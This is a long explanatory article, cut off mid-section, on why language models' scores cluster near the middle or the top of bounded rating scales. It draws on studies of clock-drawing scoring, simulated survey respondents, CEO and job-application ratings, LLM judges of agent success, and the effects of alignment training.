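# Why language models avoid extreme ratings, and whether wider scales and rescaling correct the bias

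## What is a bounded rating scale, and what does avoiding its ends mean?

A bounded rating scale is an ordered range of answers with fixed lowest and highest values, such as 1 to 5 or −10 to +10. Opinion surveys, job appraisals and medical tests have long used such scales with people. Researchers now also use them with chat models, which are language models with extra training to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The models' scores often cluster towards the middle of the scale, a pattern known as central tendency, so a strong stance can be recorded as a mild one.

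A researcher might ask a chat model to rate the policy statement "Cities should ban private cars from their centres" with one number, from −2 (strongly disagree) through 0 (neither agree nor disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). This is called direct rating. If the model answers +1 but argues for the ban without reservation whenever a user raises the subject, its rating is the same as that of a model that leans towards a ban and has doubts.

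### What the numbers stand for

The five numbers can be read as ordinal or interval. On an ordinal reading, they show only that +2 is more agreement than +1, and +1 more than 0. On an interval reading, the steps are also equal, so moving from 0 to +1 is as large a change of opinion as moving from +1 to +2. Averages and differences have a plain meaning only on the interval reading. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) treats agree–disagree scales of this kind (Likert scales) as ordinal, since nothing guarantees equal distances between the points. *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* (Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues, 2022) points out that averages of Likert ratings can keep items in the right order and still distort the distances between them. Any formula that shrinks or stretches scores, including the ones below, assumes the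 interval reading.

The midpoint also means different things on different scales. The car-ban scale is bipolar, which means it runs between two opposites and its midpoint is neutral. A scale for how toxic a comment is runs from none to a great deal, so it is unipolar and its midpoint stands for a moderate amount. If ratings drift towards the middle, a strong opinion on the car ban becomes a neutral one, and a harmless comment becomes a moderately toxic one. People also answer the two kinds of scale differently. Stefkovics and Höhne (2024), in *Examining the Link between the ‘Middle Means Typical’ Heuristic and Answer Behavior*, gave five-point scales of both kinds to 4,679 members of a German survey panel. For the statement "I tend to criticize others", 41% chose the middle of the unipolar scale and about 26% the middle of the bipolar one. Part of that gap may come from wording, because the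 unipolar midpoint read "it depends", which is easy to agree with.

The numbers printed on a scale can affect how people answer, even when its labels stay the same. Jo and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which Schwarz and colleagues kept a scale's verbal end labels but changed its numbering from 0 to 10 into −5 to +5. Respondents then chose the lower half less often, apparently because a negative number suggested the opposite of the quality being rated and not just its absence. Scales also differ in whether they accept only whole numbers or any value in the range, and in whether they have a middle answer. A scale from 0 to 5 that accepts only whole numbers has no middle answer, because its midpoint is 2.5.

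To compare scores from different scales, researchers convert them to a common range from 0 to 1. Where r is the score, a the lowest value on the scale and b the highest, the normalised score is

z = (r − a)/(b − a)

A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. A +1 on the car-ban scale and a +5 on a scale from −10 to +10 also become 0.75. The midpoint is always 0.5. The formula only matches positions on the scales. Whether a rater who answers +1 on the car-ban scale would answer +5 on the longer one has to be tested.

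### How a chat model arrives at a number

A chat model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and the software around it picks one. A rating is the result of one such pick, or of two if the score is negative and the minus sign is a separate token. For the car-ban statement, the probabilities might be 5% for −2, 10% for −1, 15% for 0, 55% for +1 and 15% for +2. If the software draws at random according to these probabilities, it will pick +2 in about one reply in seven.

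Many researchers remove the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software choose the most probable token each time. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) used this setting to study models that score medical drawings. At temperature zero, the model in the example always answers +1. It would also do so if +2 had a probability of 45% and +1 had 50%. A model can therefore give the end values substantial probability and still never answer with one. If the model writes out some reasoning first, the probabilities for the number depend on that reasoning as well as on the question.

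Models give ratings in two settings. In some studies, the model states a position, either its own or that of a person it simulates, as with the car ban. In others, it judges material it is given, such as the political leaning of a news sentence or the quality of another model's answer. A language model in this second role is called an LLM judge. Researchers can compare a judge's scores with those of human experts on the same material, and a simulated respondent's answers with the real person's. They have no such reference for a model's own stance on banning cars, so a score of +1 might be accurate or might understate a position of +2. Most of the clean measurements of central tendency therefore come from judging and simulation, and applying them to a model's own opinions requires further argument.

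### Four patterns that are easy to confuse

Suppose a rater scores ten policy statements from −10 to +10, and undistorted ratings would spread over the whole scale. The table gives those undistorted scores and four invented sets, each distorted in a different way. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean.

| Pattern | Ten scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
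| Undistorted | −10, −8, −6, −3, −1, 1, 3, 6, 8, 10 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Central tendency | −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Heaping | −10, −10, −5, −5, 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Leniency | −6, −4, −2, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 10, 10 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Low variance | 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 7 | 0.6 |

Central tendency is the crowding of scores around the midpoint, whatever the cause. Heaping is the overuse of a few favoured numbers, here the multiples of five. It need not move scores towards the middle, and in this set more scores fall at the ends than should. Leniency is a shift towards the favourable end. The lenient rater in the table has added 4 points to every score, and because the scale stops at 10, three statements share the top value. Low variance means that the scores lie close together, which can happen anywhere on the scale.

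Researchers confused low variance with central tendency before language models existed. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) reviewed more than 20 articles on the quality of human ratings in *Rating the Ratings* and complained that the field was conflating the two. They proposed using "central tendency" only for scores that cluster around the midpoint, and "restriction of range" for scores that cluster at any point. Central tendency is therefore one kind of restriction of range. The most common statistic in the articles, the standard deviation, could detect a narrow range but not where on the scale it lay. The mean is not enough by itself either, since three of the five sets above have a mean of exactly 0. A claim of central tendency needs both the location and the spread of the scores. It also needs some idea of what the undistorted scores would have been, because ten opinions that really are lukewarm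 produce the same numbers as ten stronger opinions distorted toward the midpoint.

Two models in one recent experiment illustrate this distinction. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) compared people's ratings of videos with the ratings that models predicted for them. The predictions from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, clustered near the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.82, against 1.43 for the people. The main error in Google's Gemini was scoring too low, with a mean of 2.66 against the people's 3.51. The older literature calls this severity, the opposite of leniency. Stretching scores away from the midpoint might help with Qwen, but it would lower every Gemini score that is already below the midpoint.

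A model's ratings can also look compressed because the scores they are compared with are noisier. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), a model's direct ratings of 345 generated texts had 0.24 times the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of scores calculated from each text's similarity in meaning to reference statements, which the paper calls compression. But when both methods were compared with reference ratings, their errors had standard deviations of 0.46 for the direct ratings and 0.93 for the similarity scores. The ratio of the squares of those figures is also 0.24, so the similarity scores may just have been noisier. The direct ratings were also 0.23 points too low on average, a separate error that measures of spread don't detect.

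### Endpoint avoidance and proportional compression

Central tendency itself comes in two forms that call for different corrections. A rater with endpoint avoidance refuses the outermost values and otherwise uses the scale normally. The undistorted row of the table would become −9, −8, −6, −3, −1, 1, 3, 6, 8, 9, and its standard deviation would barely move, from 6.5 to 6.2. Proportional compression shrinks every score towards the midpoint by the same factor:

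r = m + k(θ − m)

Here r is the recorded score, m is the midpoint of the scale, and θ (theta) is the position an undistorted rating would show. The compression factor k is the share of the true distance from the midpoint that remains in the recorded score. When k = 1 there is no compression, and when k = 0 every answer is the midpoint. On the car-ban scale m is 0, so with k = 0.5 a true +2 is recorded as +1. On a scale from 1 to 5, where m is 3, the same k turns a true 5 into 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. Both ratings fall from 1 to 0.75 in normalised scores, so k can be compared across scales of different lengths.

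The scores in the table's central tendency row come from this formula with k = 0.4, rounded to whole numbers. A true +10 drops by six points and a true +3 by two, so the strongest opinions are distorted most. The statements mostly keep their order, but rounding erases the difference between mild opposition and mild support. True scores of −1 and +1 shrink to −0.4 and +0.4, which both round to 0.

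A study by Zhang and colleagues provides a real example to compare with the formula. They had several models score drawings from the Clock Drawing Test, a screening test for cognitive impairment in which a patient draws a clock face and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The study used 597 drawings, about 100 for each score. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that should have scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that should have scored 5.

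Turning a 5 into a 4 on this scale corresponds to k = 0.6, since the distance from the midpoint falls from 2.5 to 1.5. If that factor held across the scale, a true 4 would become 3.4 and usually be scored 3. Instead, GPT-5 raised 26 of the true 4s to 5, and its errors on true 2s and 3s were smaller and went in both directions. This pattern is much closer to endpoint avoidance than to proportional compression, although GPT-5 did give some 5s, just not reliably to the right drawings. Some inward error is unavoidable at the ends, because a rater who misjudges a perfect drawing can only score it too low. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image-recognition model trained on clock drawings, which faces the same limit. GPT-5 erred towards the centre in 34.0% of its scores, against 25.6% for the trained model. The slope of the line relating average score to true score, a measure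 closely related to k, was only 0.049 lower for GPT-5. A single slope for the whole scale can therefore be close to normal even when most of the true 0s and 5s are scored wrongly.

Compression and leniency can also occur together, which the formula can represent with an added constant c, giving r = m + k(θ − m) + c. Models of human answering have the same two parts. *The Interval Consensus Model* (Kloft, Siepe and Heck, 2025) analyses people's answers on bounded sliders with a "shifting bias", which adds a constant, and a "scaling bias", which pulls answers towards the centre or pushes them away from it. Both are applied on a transformed scale without ends, so no prediction can fall outside the slider. As a result, the scaling factor is not the same as k. For a single point on the slider, halving the distance from the centre on the transformed scale moves a normalised 0.60 to 0.55, keeping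 half of the raw distance, but moves 0.95 to about 0.81, keeping about 70%. The simple formula is easier to read and reverse, but it is least reliable near the ends.

### The same habit in human raters

Psychologists described central tendency in people more than a century ago. Hollingworth (1913), in *Experimental Studies in Judgment*, showed students a cardboard square for five seconds and, after a pause, had them pick its match from a wall of 30 squares. On average, students judged a 7 cm square to be 0.21 cm too small when it was the largest in the series and 0.31 cm too large when it was the smallest. Their judgments moved towards the middle of the squares shown, which is not quite the same as the middle of an answer scale. Students also tended to overestimate squares in general, so Hollingworth had to separate the pull towards the centre from this constant shift.

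Researchers soon found a similar pattern in appraisals of people. Saal and colleagues trace the idea to Kingsbury, who wrote in 1922 of raters' "fear of making distinctions", and the word "lenient" to Kneeland in 1929. Survey researchers now use the term "response style" for a person's tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the question. *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles* lists a midpoint style, in which people favour the middle of the scale, an extreme style, in which they favour the two ends, and an acquiescent style, in which they tend to agree. The midpoint style biases scores most when the true score is far from the middle, as a k below 1 would.

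## How often do language models avoid the ends of a scale?

How often language models avoid the ends of a scale depends heavily on what they are rating and what the values on the scale mean. In one experiment, a model gave the lowest score to about one person in 500. In another, three-quarters of the scores fell in the top tenth of the scale. Most of the models in these experiments came out between 2024 and early 2026, and current ones may behave differently.

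### Scores that miss the ends

The clock-drawing study is the clearest example of models avoiding the ends of a scale. Its test set is balanced, so a rater who agreed with the human scorers would use all six values about equally often. GPT-5 instead raised most of the true 0s to 1 and lowered most of the true 5s to 4. Zhang and colleagues found larger errors in the same inward direction in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Gemini gave a 5 to only 3 of the 100 drawings that the human scorers had rated 5.

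Some models also made errors away from the ends of the scale. For screening, Zhang and colleagues treated any score of 3 or below as a sign of cognitive impairment. Among drawings with a true score of 4 or 5, the share scored 3 or below was 19% for GPT-5, 55% for the newer GPT-5.4, 69% for Claude and 72% for Gemini. Proportional compression with k below about 0.67 could cause this, since it turns a 4 into a score that rounds to 3. Severity could also lower these scores, but it would not raise 0s to 1.

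Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5's errors come from a scoring habit and not from a failure to see differences between drawings, since the model does give some drawings 0s and 5s. Their results support this at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 35% of the true 0s and to only 2 of the 100 true 1s, so it can tell the two groups apart to some extent but gives 0s too rarely. The evidence is weaker at the top, where GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 of the true 5s and to 26 of the true 4s, roughly as expected if it could not tell a 4 from a 5.

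The image-recognition model trained on clock drawings differed from the human score by 0.52 points on average, and GPT-5 by 0.67. But nearly the same share of their scores fell within one point of the human score, 91% for the trained model and 92% for GPT-5. On a six-point scale, a measure that ignores one-point errors will hide most endpoint avoidance. The comparison is also a little unfair to GPT-5, because the trained model had learned from thousands of scored drawings how human scorers distinguish a 4 from a 5, while GPT-5 had only a short phrase for each score. GPT-5 again raised low scores and lowered high ones when it scored 386 drawings from a separate group of Thai patients, so the pattern isn't limited to one set of drawings.

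Central tendency was stronger still when models simulated shoppers. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, used 57 surveys in which 9,300 people rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answer as simulated respondents with the same ages, incomes and other characteristics. When asked for a rating directly, the models mostly answered 3, occasionally 2 or 4, and almost never 1 or 5, whereas most of the people had answered 4 or 5.

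Maier and colleagues calculated the share of model and human answers at or below each point of the scale, then took the largest gap between the two. The gap averaged 74 percentage points for GPT-4o and 61 for Gemini. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 changed little.

The ratings still carried information about the products. The correlation between the models' average ratings and the people's reached about 80% of the highest value possible, which Maier and colleagues estimated by comparing random halves of the human samples. Nearly all of that information came from the occasional 2s and 4s. When the researchers changed the instructions to urge the models towards the upper end of the scale, the spread of ratings became slightly more like the people's, but the correlation fell because the extra high scores didn't go to the products people rated highly.

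This evidence is limited because people liked nearly every product. The average rating across the surveys was 4.0, and the survey averages had a standard deviation of only 0.1. A severe rater who marked every product down by a point would also have answered 3 much of the time. The data can't show whether the models would also have pulled an unpopular product up to 3, as central tendency requires.

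Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, found a similar cluster in ratings of real people. They asked GPT-5-mini to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executive of every S&P 500 company on a scale from 1 ("unsatisfactory") to 5 ("outstanding"). About 60% of the executives received a 3 ("meets expectations"). Those ratings could be accurate, since most executives may well have met expectations.

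Rilke and Sliwka therefore tried a scale on which each score stood for a fifth of S&P 500 chief executives, with 1 for the worst 20%. Correct ratings would give each score to about 20% of them and average 3. The model gave a 1 to 0.2% and a 2 to 3.4%. It also gave fewer 3s than before and more 4s and 5s, which raised the average from 3.41 to 3.57. The main error was leniency, although the model still almost never gave a 1.

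### What changes when the model has something to compare with

A rater may choose middle scores because the task doesn't show what an extreme case looks like. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding 30 scored example drawings to the prompt, five for each score. GPT-5 then scored 52% of the true 5s correctly, up from 22%, but still only 41% of the true 0s, up from 35%. The examples helped most at the top, where GPT-5 had been unable to tell the two best groups apart. The written instructions had described a 4 as "reasonably accurate" and a 5 as an "accurate depiction", which left much to the rater's judgment.

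They also tested whether medical language was making the model cautious by removing every clinical term and presenting the task as a check of image quality. The share of true 5s that GPT-5 scored correctly fell from 22% to 5%, while the share for true 0s barely changed, from 35% to 37%. Caution about medical verdicts is therefore an unlikely explanation, and if anything, the clinical wording had helped GPT-5 score correctly.

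An experiment by Rilke and Sliwka separates the effect of the information from that of the scale. Online workers had typed out text from hard-to-read images, ten pages of ten images each. GPT-5-mini received the number of images a worker got right on one page, together with the average (42.5%) and standard deviation (15.5 points) for 780 workers. On the scale with verbal labels, it gave 56.5% of the workers the middle score. On the scale of fifths, the central tendency and the leniency disappeared.

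The model needed both comparable data and a scale that defined each score. It had the same facts about the same workers each time, so it could always rank them, but the verbal scale didn't specify how good a result had to be to count as better than "meets expectations". For the chief executives, the model had the scale of fifths but no performance figures, and its ratings were still far from the target.

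Rilke and Sliwka also had the model estimate each worker's result over all ten pages, from 0 to 100, after seeing one page. Its estimates rose by only 0.525 points for each extra percentage point on that page, and a worker who scored 90% on it received about 67. These estimates were close to the best possible, although they look like compression with k near 0.5. One page is a noisy sample, most workers are nearer to 42.5%, and an exceptional page is often partly luck. A regression of the workers' actual results on their one-page scores gave nearly the same line. People who rated the same workers also followed that line on average, but individual raters strayed much further from it, and the model's typical error was about 9 points smaller than theirs. A pull towards the average can therefore be correct when the evidence is weak, so an inward shift is not necessarily a bias.

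Missing context also seems to matter when a model turns words into numbers. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, told Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend more time on innovation, and varied only the word for how much more. The model then set the share of time, from 0 to 1. Ten words produced five median values:

| Words | Median share |
|---|---|
| moderately | 0.45 |
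| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 0.50 |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | between 0.60 and 0.70 |
| drastically, dramatically | 0.70 |

All ten medians lie within a quarter of the available range. At temperature zero, the model gave the same number in every run for four words that mean different things in ordinary speech. It could produce other numbers, because when a prompt named an exact share, the model set that share.

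This is an allocation task with one model and no right answer to compare with. "Slightly more" time is also hard to interpret as an amount without knowing the current share. When Tabach stated a current share of 0% or 5%, the gap between weak and strong words widened to about 0.40. At a current share of 75%, all ten words gave 0.80. The cluster at 0.50 could reflect a pull towards the midpoint or heaping on a familiar default.

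### Middle options in opinion surveys

Researchers usually test models on survey questions about values by changing the answer options and seeing how the answers change. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, put 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, to nine chat models. They asked each version of each question 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews.

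One of the changes was to add a middle option to scales that had none, or remove it from scales that had one. With a middle option available, the average answers of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B moved towards the centre on every type of scale. Smaller models were inconsistent overall, though all nine moved towards the centre when a four-point scale became a five-point one. The effect was stronger on longer scales. With eleven options, every model except the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, chose the middle one significantly more often than any other.

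These results show heavy use of the middle option, but not necessarily a distortion. Adding a middle option moves the average towards the middle of the scale if any answers switch to it, and a rater with no opinion should switch. Rupprecht and colleagues also compared how often the middle option was chosen with how often it would be chosen at random, but there is no reason to expect real opinions to spread evenly over eleven options.

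The same experiment also found a bias that pushes answers towards one end of the scale. All nine models chose an answer more often when it came last in the list, and on an ordered scale the last substantive answer is an end value. When Rupprecht and colleagues reversed the options, moving an answer such as "very important" from first place to last, Llama 3.1 8B chose it more than 20 times as often. The effect was much smaller in the other models, but researchers who use only one order could easily mistake it for a strong opinion.

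Order effects can also produce an average near the middle when a model does not avoid the ends of the scale. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models favoured certain positions and labels, such as the option marked "A". When the researchers randomised the order to cancel this out, the answers moved towards an even spread across all the options, regardless of model size. Uniformly random answers to a five-point question average 3, although two in five fall on an end value.

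### Scores that crowd at the top

In other tasks the scores cluster at the favourable end. Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini write applications at five quality levels for three entry-level jobs. A separate copy of the model, which was not told the intended levels, then rated them. On the scale with verbal labels, most applications at the lowest level received a 2 or 3, and most at the next level received a 3 or 4. The model rated the strong applications more accurately.

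Weak applications received ratings above their intended quality, while strong ones received ratings close to it, so the scores shrank towards the top of the scale rather than its midpoint. Ratings rose by an average of 0.73 points for each one-step rise in intended quality, which on its own would look like proportional compression. Some of the error may lie in the applications, since a model trying to write a bad application may not write a very bad one.

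The crowding is more extreme when models check the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested multimodal models, which read images as well as text, on judging whether agents had completed tasks on websites and computers. In one version, the model rated its confidence in the agent's success from 1 to 10. After conversion to a range from 0 to 1, 74% of the scores fell in the top tenth and 10% in the bottom tenth. Only about 47% of the attempts had succeeded.

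Andrade and colleagues tried 28 versions of the scale, with different labels, orders and numbers of options, and the models' answers clustered at the high end in almost all of them. Scales with verbal categories gave slightly more balanced results than numerical ones. The models rarely chose an "uncertain" option, even for ambiguous attempts. In the main comparison, which used the categories success, partial success and failure, all 14 model set-ups judged too favourably, by an average of between 8 percentage points (GPT-5) and 41 (Gemini 2.5 Lite).

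The task explains part of the difference from the clock drawings. An agent either completes its task or doesn't, so a well-informed judge should give many scores near the ends of the scale. The error is that too many of those scores are at the same end. Confidence scores also measure something different from quality scores, since a model can be very sure that a piece of work is mediocre.

When Maier and colleagues left out the shoppers' personal characteristics in a version that collected written answers instead of numbers, Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings were mostly 4s and 5s rather than clustering at the midpoint. These ratings closely matched the human distribution but distinguished popular products from unpopular ones much less well.

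### Strong stances on opinion questions

The most direct evidence that language models don't generally avoid end values comes from opinion questions. In *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) gave ten models five-point questions on 20 topics, including free speech, surrogacy and immigration. The models could also answer "neutral" or refuse. Kour and colleagues measured the strength of the answers by averaging scores of 1 for an end value, 0.5 for a mild answer and 0 for a neutral answer or refusal.

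With direct rating, scores ran from 0.36 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B to 0.79 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A model that always gave mild answers would score 0.5. Only end values score higher than that, so Llama must have given them in at least 58% of its answers, averaged over the topics. Qwen must have been neutral or refused at least 28% of the time. Choosing at random among the five graded answers would give 0.6, and seven of the ten models scored below that, so most of them used strong answers sparingly. It is impossible to say whether they used them too sparingly without knowing what they should have answered.

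Kour and colleagues tested whether more reasoning would make models more neutral and found no consistent effect. When the models reasoned before answering, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.45 to 0.64 and Qwen's from 0.36 to 0.54, but Llama 3.3's fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The ten models' scores were also closer together with reasoning. Newer versions scored higher than older ones from the same company, though only slightly for OpenAI, and the two Llama models also differed greatly in size.

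How far the models moved from neutral also depended on the topic. They took firm, consistent sides on women's rights, LGBTQ+ rights and the environment, but stayed close to neutral on religion and individualism. An average over all topics would hide this difference.

There are reasons to be cautious about the strongest results. Kour and colleagues wrote the questions with help from Llama 3.3 70B, the model that then gave the strongest answers, and did not have people check the questions for balance. Their sample question lists "strongly agree" as option A, the label that models favoured in the census experiment. A model that tended to choose A would strongly agree with questions that lean in opposite directions, and so contradict itself. The models with the strongest answers were indeed the least consistent within a topic, though this is partly because only strong answers can lie far apart.

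Strong positions can also cancel out in an overall score. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 43 models (31 in an earlier version) with members of the US Congress, Supreme Court justices and a national sample of voters. The models answered the same questions as each group, including 1,221 votes in Congress and 46 survey questions. The researchers used the pattern of answers to place models and people on a common scale from liberal to conservative.

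Many models looked moderate overall, but a single model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one topic and to the right of strong Republicans on another. This is good evidence that a model can look moderate overall without giving moderate answers. It is weaker evidence about rating scales, because the prompt for the votes in Congress allowed only "yay", "nay" or "abstain". A model that would have rated a bill +1 and one that would have rated it +2 would both vote "yay". The models were also prompted to answer as a voter, a judge or a legislator, so their answers show the positions they took in those roles.

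### Where central tendency appears and where it does not

The table sorts the graded ratings by the main pattern in the scores.

| Task and scale | Models | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Clock drawings, 0 to 5 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet | Central tendency, strongest at the ends |
| Purchase intent as a simulated shopper, 1 to 5 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Strong central tendency |
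| Chief executives, verbal labels | GPT-5-mini | Central tendency with some leniency |
| Chief executives, fifths of the group | GPT-5-mini | Leniency, lowest score almost unused |
| Typing results, verbal labels | GPT-5-mini | Central tendency |
| Typing results, fifths of the group | GPT-5-mini | Neither |
| Job applications, verbal labels | GPT-5-mini | Leniency |
| Success of AI agents, 1 to 10 | Multimodal models | Crowding at the top |
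| Value questions, eleven options | Eight of nine chat models | Middle option most common |
| Opinion questions, five options | Ten chat models | Mixed, with mostly end values in one model |

Central tendency is most common when a model judges a matter of degree, the labels are loosely defined, and the prompt doesn't show how other cases compare. It is least common when the question is effectively yes or no, or when models reliably take a side on the topic. A tendency to approve can also outweigh central tendency, as with the job applications. The evidence on opinions is weaker than the number of answers suggests, because there is no reference to check the models' opinions against.

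No developer's models are free of this bias, and size doesn't predict it in any simple way. In the two studies of opinion questions, Llama 3.3 70B's answers moved towards the centre when Rupprecht and colleagues added a middle option, but it gave the strongest answers of any model in the test by Kour and colleagues, which always included a neutral option. GPT-5 rated the best clock drawings too low and AI agents too high. A compression factor measured on one task may therefore be wrong for the same model on another.

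## Why do models avoid the ends?

A single cause is unlikely to explain all of these patterns, since the same model can favour the middle of the scale on one task and the top on another. The five main candidates are the training that turns a base model into a chat model, imitation of human raters, hedging under uncertainty, the limits of the scale itself, and deliberate training towards political neutrality. These causes would make scores cluster in different places, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

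### Training a base model to chat

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it on examples of good answers (instruction tuning) and usually on people's preferences between answers. Researchers often call the whole process alignment. If alignment causes central tendency, a chat model's scores should be closer to the midpoint than its base model's scores for the same material.

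*Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The models scored machine translations in seven language pairs, corrections of grammatical errors in English and Japanese, and the difficulty of words in nine languages. Every task used a scale from 0 to 9, and each final score was the average of ten answers.

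The study uses kurtosis to measure how tightly scores cluster. It is 0 for a bell curve, negative for scores that spread more evenly, and very large when nearly all scores share one value and a few lie far away. For example, kurtosis is about 5 if 90 of 100 scores are 8 and the rest are 2, and about 95 if 99 are 8 and one is 2.

The table shows the kurtosis before and after alignment for three of the language pairs. The human scores for English–German had a kurtosis of 1.48.

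| Model | English–German | Nepali–English | Sinhala–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.27 → 128.17 | −0.34 → 0.45 | −0.37 → 1.97 |
| Mistral | 0.41 → 52.92 | 0.58 → −0.19 | 1.38 → 0.03 |
| Llama 3 | 2.53 → 21.05 | −0.64 → −0.95 | −0.36 → −1.13 |
| Qwen2 | 0.53 → 4.21 | −0.39 → −0.77 | 0.48 → −0.85 |

(The paper also prints 21.05 for Qwen2 on English–German, but this is probably a copy of Llama 3's figure.)

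The English–German results are the strongest. Across all translation tests, kurtosis rose in only 15 of 28 comparisons, including all seven for Gemma but just one for Qwen2. It rose more consistently on the other tasks: in all 12 comparisons for grammar and 30 of 36 for word difficulty. Sato and colleagues suggest that the effect is weak for Nepali and Sinhala because alignment data contains little of either language. But kurtosis rose in all four models for Sinhala word difficulty, so the scarcity of Sinhala data can't fully explain the weak effect in translation.

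These results show heaping rather than a pull to the midpoint. The chat models' translation scores clustered near 8 (0.89 when normalised), even though the human scores were distributed differently for each language pair. Kurtosis doesn't depend on where the cluster lies, so it would be just as high if the most common score were 4.

Sato and colleagues acknowledge that the base models may have followed the instructions poorly and answered more or less at random, which could explain their low kurtosis. Averages of ten random numbers form a bell curve, which has a kurtosis near 0 whatever the model was reading. In most comparisons the chat model agreed better with the human scores, despite its clustering. All eight models are small and date from 2023 or 2024.

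Other experiments are stronger evidence that alignment reduces the variety of a model's answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose among options with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They measured the share of answers that would have to change to match those probabilities. In OLMo 2, whose developer has released a version from every stage of training, this share averaged 0.236 for the base model. It rose to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferred answers and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

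To check whether more training of any kind would have the same effect, Jang and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5 with a great deal of extra training that did not involve following instructions. Its error was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the chat model. They also scaled the change that instruction tuning had made to a model's weights down and up, and the error grew with the size of the change.

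When instructed to choose the first of five options half the time and the last the other half, GPT-4o chose the first in all 200 attempts. Alignment can therefore make a model repeat an end value as well as a middle one.

More direct evidence of endpoint avoidance comes from a task with no right answer. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability of each number when a model is asked for a random integer in a given range. Base models gave each end value 0.30 to 0.60 times the average probability of the numbers in between. In chat models, the typical ratio was below 0.001. The base models' prompts included two worked examples with answers well inside the range, which may have contributed to these models' avoidance of the ends.

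When models were prompted to pick a random number from 1 to 5, the most likely answer was 3 in 30 of 33 tests of chat models and 13 of 16 tests of base models. A model that defaulted to 3 when it had no basis for choosing a rating would appear to show central tendency on a five-point scale. On longer ranges, the most common answer was not the midpoint. It was 7 for 1 to 10 and 42 for 1 to 100. However, picking a random number is different from rating something, and none of the models tested had more than 8 billion parameters.

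Alignment can move answers to questions about values or politics away from the middle. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares four pairs of base and chat models on three socially desirable qualities: benevolence, agreeableness and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. Scores rose after instruction tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points. The shift is towards the favourable end, as in leniency.

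Aldahoul and colleagues found that, on US survey questions, the base versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B were near the political centre, while their chat versions were close to the average strong Democrat. The base models looked moderate because they gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, and alignment made their answers more consistent. The models could only support or oppose each policy, so the results don't show whether alignment also made their opinions milder.

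Alignment therefore narrows a model's answers and often shifts them, but the direction of the shift depends on the task. Alignment alone can't explain why the answers settle in the middle.

### Imitation of human raters

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models that scored clock drawings may have learned from people to avoid extremes. Alignment rewards answers that people prefer, and people tend to avoid extreme ratings. Zhang and colleagues did not test this idea, and their prompt changes could not have tested it because they left the models' training unchanged.

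A model could learn to avoid extreme ratings during pretraining or alignment. The pretraining text contains many human ratings, such as reviews and survey results. Alignment adds people's judgments of the model's own answers, but these people usually choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each on a scale. Their dislike of extreme ratings would affect the model only if they also preferred answers that sounded moderate.

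If models imitate people, their ratings should resemble human ratings of the same kind of thing. The simulated shoppers are a clear counterexample, because the models mostly answered 3 where people had answered 4 or 5. The models could have learned from ratings of other products, or from a general belief that 3 is a typical answer, but the imitation theory is hard to disprove if any human ratings can count as the source.

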